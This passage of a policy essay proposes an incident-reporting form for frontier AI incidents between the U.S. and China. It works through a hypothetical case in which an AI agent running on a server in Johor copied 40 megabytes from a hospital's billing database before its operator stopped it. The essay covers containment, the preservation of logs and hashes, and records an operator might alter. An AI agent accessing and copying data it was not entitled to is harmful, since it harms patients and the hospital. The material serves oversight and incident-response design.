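*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* calls for incident reports to include a model card, the type of failure, the impact, whether the agent has been contained, and what will happen next. A model card is a developer's general description of a model, so it wouldn't show that the model was running in Johor that night. The list also leaves out the server's location and the records that could support the report.

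The form below is a hypothetical alternative. The example is a message that Beijing might send on 18 June, four days after the break-in.

| Field | Example | What Washington could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the incident | 14 June, 18:13 to 18:41 UTC; clock accurate to two minutes | The hospital's log |
| When the government learned of it | 17 June, 01:00 UTC, from the operator | The operator's first message, if Beijing shares it |
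| Server region | Johor, Malaysia; server address and provider's name attached | The hospital's log and the provider's rental records |
| Model family | Name of a Chinese open-weight family; operator ran its own copy | A saved attestation, or weaker evidence from the agent's behaviour |
| Affected systems | One hospital's billing database; 40 megabytes copied; other systems not yet checked | The hospital's log and the provider's connection records |
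| Containment | Operator stopped the agent on 14 June at 19:05 UTC; checking for other copies | Connection records after that time |
| Log commitment | Operator will keep the instruction and the agent's steps until 14 December; hashes attached | The original records, if the operator later discloses them |

The form uses UTC, the international time standard, because local times can cause confusion about dates. When it is 02:13 on 15 June in Johor, it is 14:13 on 14 June in Ohio. The estimate of clock accuracy would help the provider search the right minutes.

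Either government should be able to write "unknown" in any field and send the form within 24 hours of learning about the incident. An official who has to fill every box may guess, and a wrong guess can later look like a lie. Corrections should be numbered and leave the earlier version intact so that the recipient can see what changed. Some changes are innocent, such as the growing count of affected Australian sites.

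The sender shouldn't describe an unpatched software flaw on the form. It can report the flaw directly to whoever maintains the software, and tell the other government only that it has done so.

Beijing can promise to preserve only the records it can reach. It could commit to preserving the billing company's records, while Malaysia or the provider separately committed to preserving the connection log. The operator would also have had four days to change the employee's instruction, and the hashes would come too late to show its wording before 18 June.

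The form has no field for intent because the reporting state would always call the incident an accident. The log commitment at least makes the employee's instruction harder to alter after the report. If Beijing later said that the company had lost the instruction, Washington would know which record was missing and who had promised to keep it.
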